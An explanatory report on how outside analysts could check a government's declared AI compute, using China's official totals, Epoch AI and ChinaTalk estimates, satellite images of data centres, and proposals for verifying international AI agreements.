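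Until 30 April 2026, Epoch AI excluded smuggled chips from its ownership data. It estimated that China had roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production at the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips raised its estimate of China's total by about half, although China's actual stock had not changed.

### A Chinese site seen from above

Satellite images can show that some of these chips are in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the start of land clearing in October 2023. Its researchers looked for blurred colours over the cooling fans, a sign that the fans are turning, and for water vapour and parked cars. By August 2026 they judged three buildings to be operating, with 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

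The estimate had doubled from 41,000 since May because Epoch concluded that one more building had started up. Judging whether a building is running can therefore affect the estimate more than the error in the cooling model does. Epoch also assumes that about 76 per cent of the server racks are in use, a reported rate for the whole district. If all the racks were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e.

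Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's Horinger campus is one of China's largest AI data centres, but has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. It holds less than 5 per cent of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. Researchers would have to find at least 22 sites of this size to account for that total from images alone, and more if many of the chips are in smaller buildings.

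## Could open-source estimates check a government's compute declaration?

Outsiders using today's methods would probably notice if a country as secretive as China declared only half of its AI compute, but would probably not notice if it left out a fifth. As with military spending, an analyst would establish what the declaration covers, build an independent estimate, adjust it to the declaration's definition, and decide whether the remaining gap is large enough to raise with the government.

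### Making the two figures comparable

Suppose a government declares that it had 700,000 H100e of AI compute on 30 June. An analyst would first need to know which chips the figure includes. It could cover chips in the country, chips that the country's companies own, or all the chips those companies can use, including rented ones.

A declaration in operations per second would also have to give the numerical precision (how many bits the chips use for each number), because an H100 performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones.

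The date of a figure matters much more for computing capacity than for tanks. China's official total for AI computing grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, or about 8 per cent a month. At that rate, a June declaration and a September estimate would differ by about 25 per cent even if both were exact. Chips also take time to install, so those counted in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* may not all be running yet.

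An analyst might adjust a supply estimate for the invented country like this:

| Item | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips sold to the country's companies by 30 June | 1,150,000 |
| Chips those companies keep abroad | −150,000 |
| Chips delivered but not yet installed | −60,000 |
| Older chips that the declaration excludes | −40,000 |
| Foreign companies' chips in the country | +100,000 |
| **Comparable estimate** | **1,000,000** |

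The adjustments reduce the gap from 450,000 H100e (64 per cent of the declaration) to 300,000 (43 per cent).

The analyst should also add up the compute at every site that researchers have found. If those sites held 900,000 H100e, the declared 700,000 would be in doubt whatever the sales data showed. A lower total would be less useful, because the analyst would have to guess how much compute is at sites nobody has found. Scaling the total up by Epoch's coverage percentage would not give an independent estimate, because that percentage depends on the sales data.

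### The smallest omission the check could detect

ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for China's compute extends roughly a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 either side of its central estimate. A factor of 1.6 would give the invented country a range of 625,000 to 1.6 million. That includes the declared 700,000, so the declaration could be honest.

A factor of 1.25 might suit a country that buys most of its chips from companies with detailed public accounts. Epoch's estimates for two generations of Nvidia chips were off by 8 and 15 per cent. With this factor, the range would start at 800,000, and the analyst would have good reason to ask about the difference.

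Suppose that 90 per cent of estimates fall within a factor f of the true stock, T, and that an analyst questions any declaration below the estimate divided by f. A government that honestly declares T would then be questioned by mistake about 5 per cent of the time.

If the estimate equals T, the analyst would notice any declaration below T/f, which omits more than 1 − 1/f of the stock. But the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so an omission of exactly that size has only an even chance of being detected. For a 95 per cent chance, the omission must be at least 1 − 1/f² of the stock, because the analyst must still notice it when the estimate is as low as T/f. The table shows both thresholds for a true stock of 1 million H100e.

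| Error factor | Omission with an even chance of detection | Omission with a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91,000 (9%) | 174,000 (17%) |
| 1.25 | 200,000 (20%) | 360,000 (36%) |
| 1.6 | 375,000 (38%) | 609,000 (61%) |

The right threshold depends on what follows an alarm. A mistaken but polite request for clarification does little harm, so an analyst might accept one false alarm in ten. For an estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.6, that would lower the omission with an even chance of being detected from 38 to 31 per cent. Keeping the original false-alarm rate and averaging in a second, fully independent estimate of the same quality would lower it to about 28 per cent.

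These omissions are large enough to hide training runs that proposed AI agreements would forbid. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which limit the total operations used to train a model. The strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If 375,000 undeclared H100s ran at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 11 weeks and 10²⁴ in about two hours. A check on the national total would therefore be far too coarse to enforce such limits.

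A government's compute declaration would be much easier to check if it listed compute site by site, as states did with their tanks under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces. Finding one large data centre missing from the list would show that the declaration was incomplete, without any need to estimate the national total.

Errors at different sites would also partly cancel out. Epoch gives an error factor of 1.4, at 80 per cent confidence, for the power at a single site. For 25 equal sites with unrelated errors, the total would be within about 7 per cent at the same confidence. But if analysts assumed the wrong chip at all 25, that error would not cancel out.

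### What China's official totals count

The nearest thing to a national compute declaration is the total that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announces for "intelligent" computing power. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* uses this term for computing suited to AI.

On 20 October 2026, ministry official Xie Cun said that China had 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September. 周 and 赵 (2026) reported his statement for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. One exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is a billion billion operations a second.

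That report does not give the numerical precision, but reports of earlier totals do. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the March total as 16-bit, and a Xinhua report carried by the National Bureau of Statistics of China described the June total the same way. The June report also gave year-on-year growth of 177 per cent, which implies a total of about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the ministry's figure for that date as 788 EFLOPS. The 2025 totals therefore almost certainly use 16-bit numbers too.

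Older totals seem to use a different numerical precision from newer ones. China had 280 EFLOPS of total computing power at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). In the first quarter of 2025, intelligent computing alone was 748 EFLOPS, according to the Digital China Summit (2025).

China is very unlikely to have multiplied its AI compute by eight in three months. The ministry most likely switched from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit operations, which chips perform faster. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS as a 32-bit figure, which fits the older total of 280 EFLOPS.

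The table converts the newer totals into H100 equivalents at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second per H100.

| Date | Official total, EFLOPS | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 0.76 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.06 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 |

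(The September 2025 total follows from the 146 per cent growth announced a year later. The December figure comes from Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).)

Comparing compute figures without accounting for numerical precision can create a huge but false gap. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the March total with China's computing power on the Top500 list of supercomputers and raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of compute. The Top500 ranks individual machines by their speed on 64-bit numbers, and owners choose whether to enter them. Because the list is not a count of China's AI chips, the ratio of 6,000 is not evidence that China is hiding any.

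### Checking China's total against outside estimates

A fairer comparison uses estimates of the AI chips physically inside China around the end of 2025, when the official total was equivalent to 1.61 million H100s.

| Estimate | Million H100e | Difference from official total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.82 | +13% |
| Epoch AI | 1.86 | +16% |
| ChinaTalk, without smuggled chips | 1.36 | −15% |
| Epoch AI, without smuggled chips | 1.2 | −25% |

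With an error factor of 1.6, none of these differences would justify questioning the official total. That total is higher than both estimates that leave out smuggled chips, which is weak evidence that it includes some.

ChinaTalk appears to have reached its estimate without using the official total, since a reader raised that total in a comment under the article and asked whether it changed the result. The match is therefore some evidence that both figures are roughly right.

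The match could still be partly luck. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip zeros. If Chinese officials added up these higher speeds, their total would equal only about 0.8 million H100s, roughly half of either outside estimate. The official total may also include older chips that the outside estimates omit.

The growth in the official total is harder to explain than the total itself. The total rose by the equivalent of about 540,000 H100s in the last three months of 2025, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's production for the whole year. Data centres may have switched on many chips they had received earlier, or the ministry may have started counting more sites.

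Growth in 2026 fits the outside estimates better. The total rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months. Three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for the year would supply 660,000 of that, and smuggling at the rate ChinaTalk estimated for 2025 would supply another 234,000. Other Chinese chipmakers and legal imports could plausibly account for the rest.

The Chinese government may not have precise data either. According to CGTN's figures, its national monitoring platform was connected to 1,370 of the 1,880 EFLOPS the government reported in spring 2026, or 73 per cent. Officials must have obtained the figure for the rest in some other way.

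### What governments and operators have to report

No treaty in force appears to require a state to declare its AI compute. The eight international schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed are all proposals, although seven include a registry of chip locations. China announces its totals at press conferences, and it could stop announcing them or change the definition again.

A European Commission regulation requires data centre operators, rather than governments, to report to a European database if their installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Every year they report information such as floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and waste heat, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved*. The article's list does not include the number of AI chips.

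The 500-kilowatt threshold covers sites far too small for satellites to identify reliably, since that much power would run only about 360 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Installed power would also give outsiders an upper limit on a country's compute. If its data centres had 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment, they could hold about 714,000 H100s, or newer Nvidia chips that might provide 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The true figure would be much lower if most of the equipment did ordinary work such as storing files.

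Two features of the scheme limit its use as a check on governments. Data centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt, according to EUDCA, the European industry association. The database also holds the information in aggregated form, though the directive behind it requires member states to make data centres publish some energy data themselves, according to the European Commission. A draft regulation from the European Commission (2026) would use the reported data to rate data centres' energy efficiency, but the ratings would not show what chips the centres contain.

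### The case for watching large sites and chip factories

The vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, are in a relatively small number of large data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that this concentration makes the chips much easier to track.

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely mainly on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in its sample. The four it missed were all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

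Cooling equipment makes large sites easier to spot than small ones. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a shipping container.

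The supply of chips is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named owner. (These totals match Epoch's figures in H100 equivalents, so they are probably not counts of physical chips.)

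Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained part to about a million, which would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is loose, because a million H100e is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

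### The case against relying on images

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. They calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A cluster that size is too small for satellites to detect reliably. Progress in distributed training, which lets separate data centres work on the same model, could allow many such clusters to replace one large site.

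Scher and Thiergart also doubt that monitoring electricity use, which Akash Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024, would reveal a secret site of this size. The world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, and more than 80 per cent of data centre power went to work other than AI when they wrote. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, and inspectors could track each chip from there.

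Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect any agreement to rely on declarations for most existing chips, so someone would still have to look for chips that governments left out. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centres, but they think monitoring data centres may be enough in a less adversarial setting, such as a government regulating its own companies.

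Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and his co-authors give open sources a smaller role. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six main layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
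- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They list satellite images and open-source information among 15 supplementary methods, each of which either cannot complete any part of the verification task or can clearly be evaded. The standard is demanding because they want methods that work against a state determined to hide violations. Most of their own technical layers do not yet meet it, since several depend on technology that nobody has built or thoroughly tested.

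Baker and colleagues still see a use for satellite images, because evading them costs money and involves more people, any of whom might reveal the work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could restrict secret work to a small, carefully chosen group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce how many staff AI development needs.

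Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about satellites but reach a similar conclusion about deliberate concealment. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. They add that their limit of 10,000 comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

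Even a perfect count of the chips in a country would not show who uses them. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the ones they use. It only recently began estimating use, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers just five developers.

A national declaration could miss compute that companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies is outside China, so China could accurately declare every chip on its territory and still omit that share. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would not cover it either, because it includes only chips and servers that physically enter China.

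ChinaTalk recommends that the United States require cloud companies to identify their customers. That would help the American government check a Chinese declaration, but researchers could use the information only if somebody published it. The requirement also would not cover compute that Chinese companies rent from providers outside American jurisdiction.

Military use is even harder to check. *The Closing Window* points out that an honest state also has to convince its rivals that it has no large stock of untracked chips, and that sensitive military sites could make this difficult. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of data centres that run classified networks. A company could also do military work in an ordinary commercial data centre, and the building would look the same from above.

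Much of the disagreement over open sources is therefore about what a declaration has to prove. Outsiders can test a statement that a country has about 700,000 H100e at 30 named sites, but they have almost no way to test whether any of those chips is used for military work.

### Compute compared with budgets, tanks and warheads

Researchers estimating compute can start from some disclosed figures, as FAS did when it estimated the American nuclear stockpile. Nvidia, Amazon and Cambricon have published chip numbers, and China now has an official series in one unit. These figures go out of date much faster than warhead counts. China's September 2025 computing total would have been 59 per cent too low a year later.

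Fast growth in compute makes old estimation errors less important, whereas they matter more in a shrinking tank fleet. Suppose an estimate of compute is 20 per cent too high and the true stock then grows by 146 per cent a year. If analysts count every new chip correctly, the error falls to 8 per cent after one year and 3 per cent after two. Errors in counting new chips matter much more, because most of the stock is always recent.

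Analysts can count tanks parked in the open, but they have to infer the number of chips in a data centre from its power and cooling. The CIA had a similar problem estimating the Soviet defence budget, because it had good weapons counts but the wrong prices. Even if Epoch measures a data centre's cooling almost perfectly, its chip count will be wrong if it assumes the wrong number of chips per megawatt.

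Comparing exporters' and importers' trade records can help check declarations of both arms and computing power, but the records reveal less about chips than about tanks. Epoch found signs of smuggling in Malaysian and Chinese customs data, but those data were in dollars, and a shipment's value does not show which chips it contains.

Factories could provide a third record of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of chip production in which inspectors would compare each entry with factory logs, customs documents and buyers' purchase records. The registry would probably reduce the error factor for newly made chips more than better satellite images would. It would help less with chips that had already been smuggled, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes monitoring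 the black market separately.

SIPRI depends mainly on data from governments, whereas Epoch depends heavily on data from companies. This gives Epoch some protection against false figures, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading its investors. Huawei is not listed, so this protection does not apply to its figures. A government that wanted to hide its compute could also order its companies to disclose less. Analysts would then have to use a larger error factor, and the government could leave more chips out of its declaration without anyone noticing.
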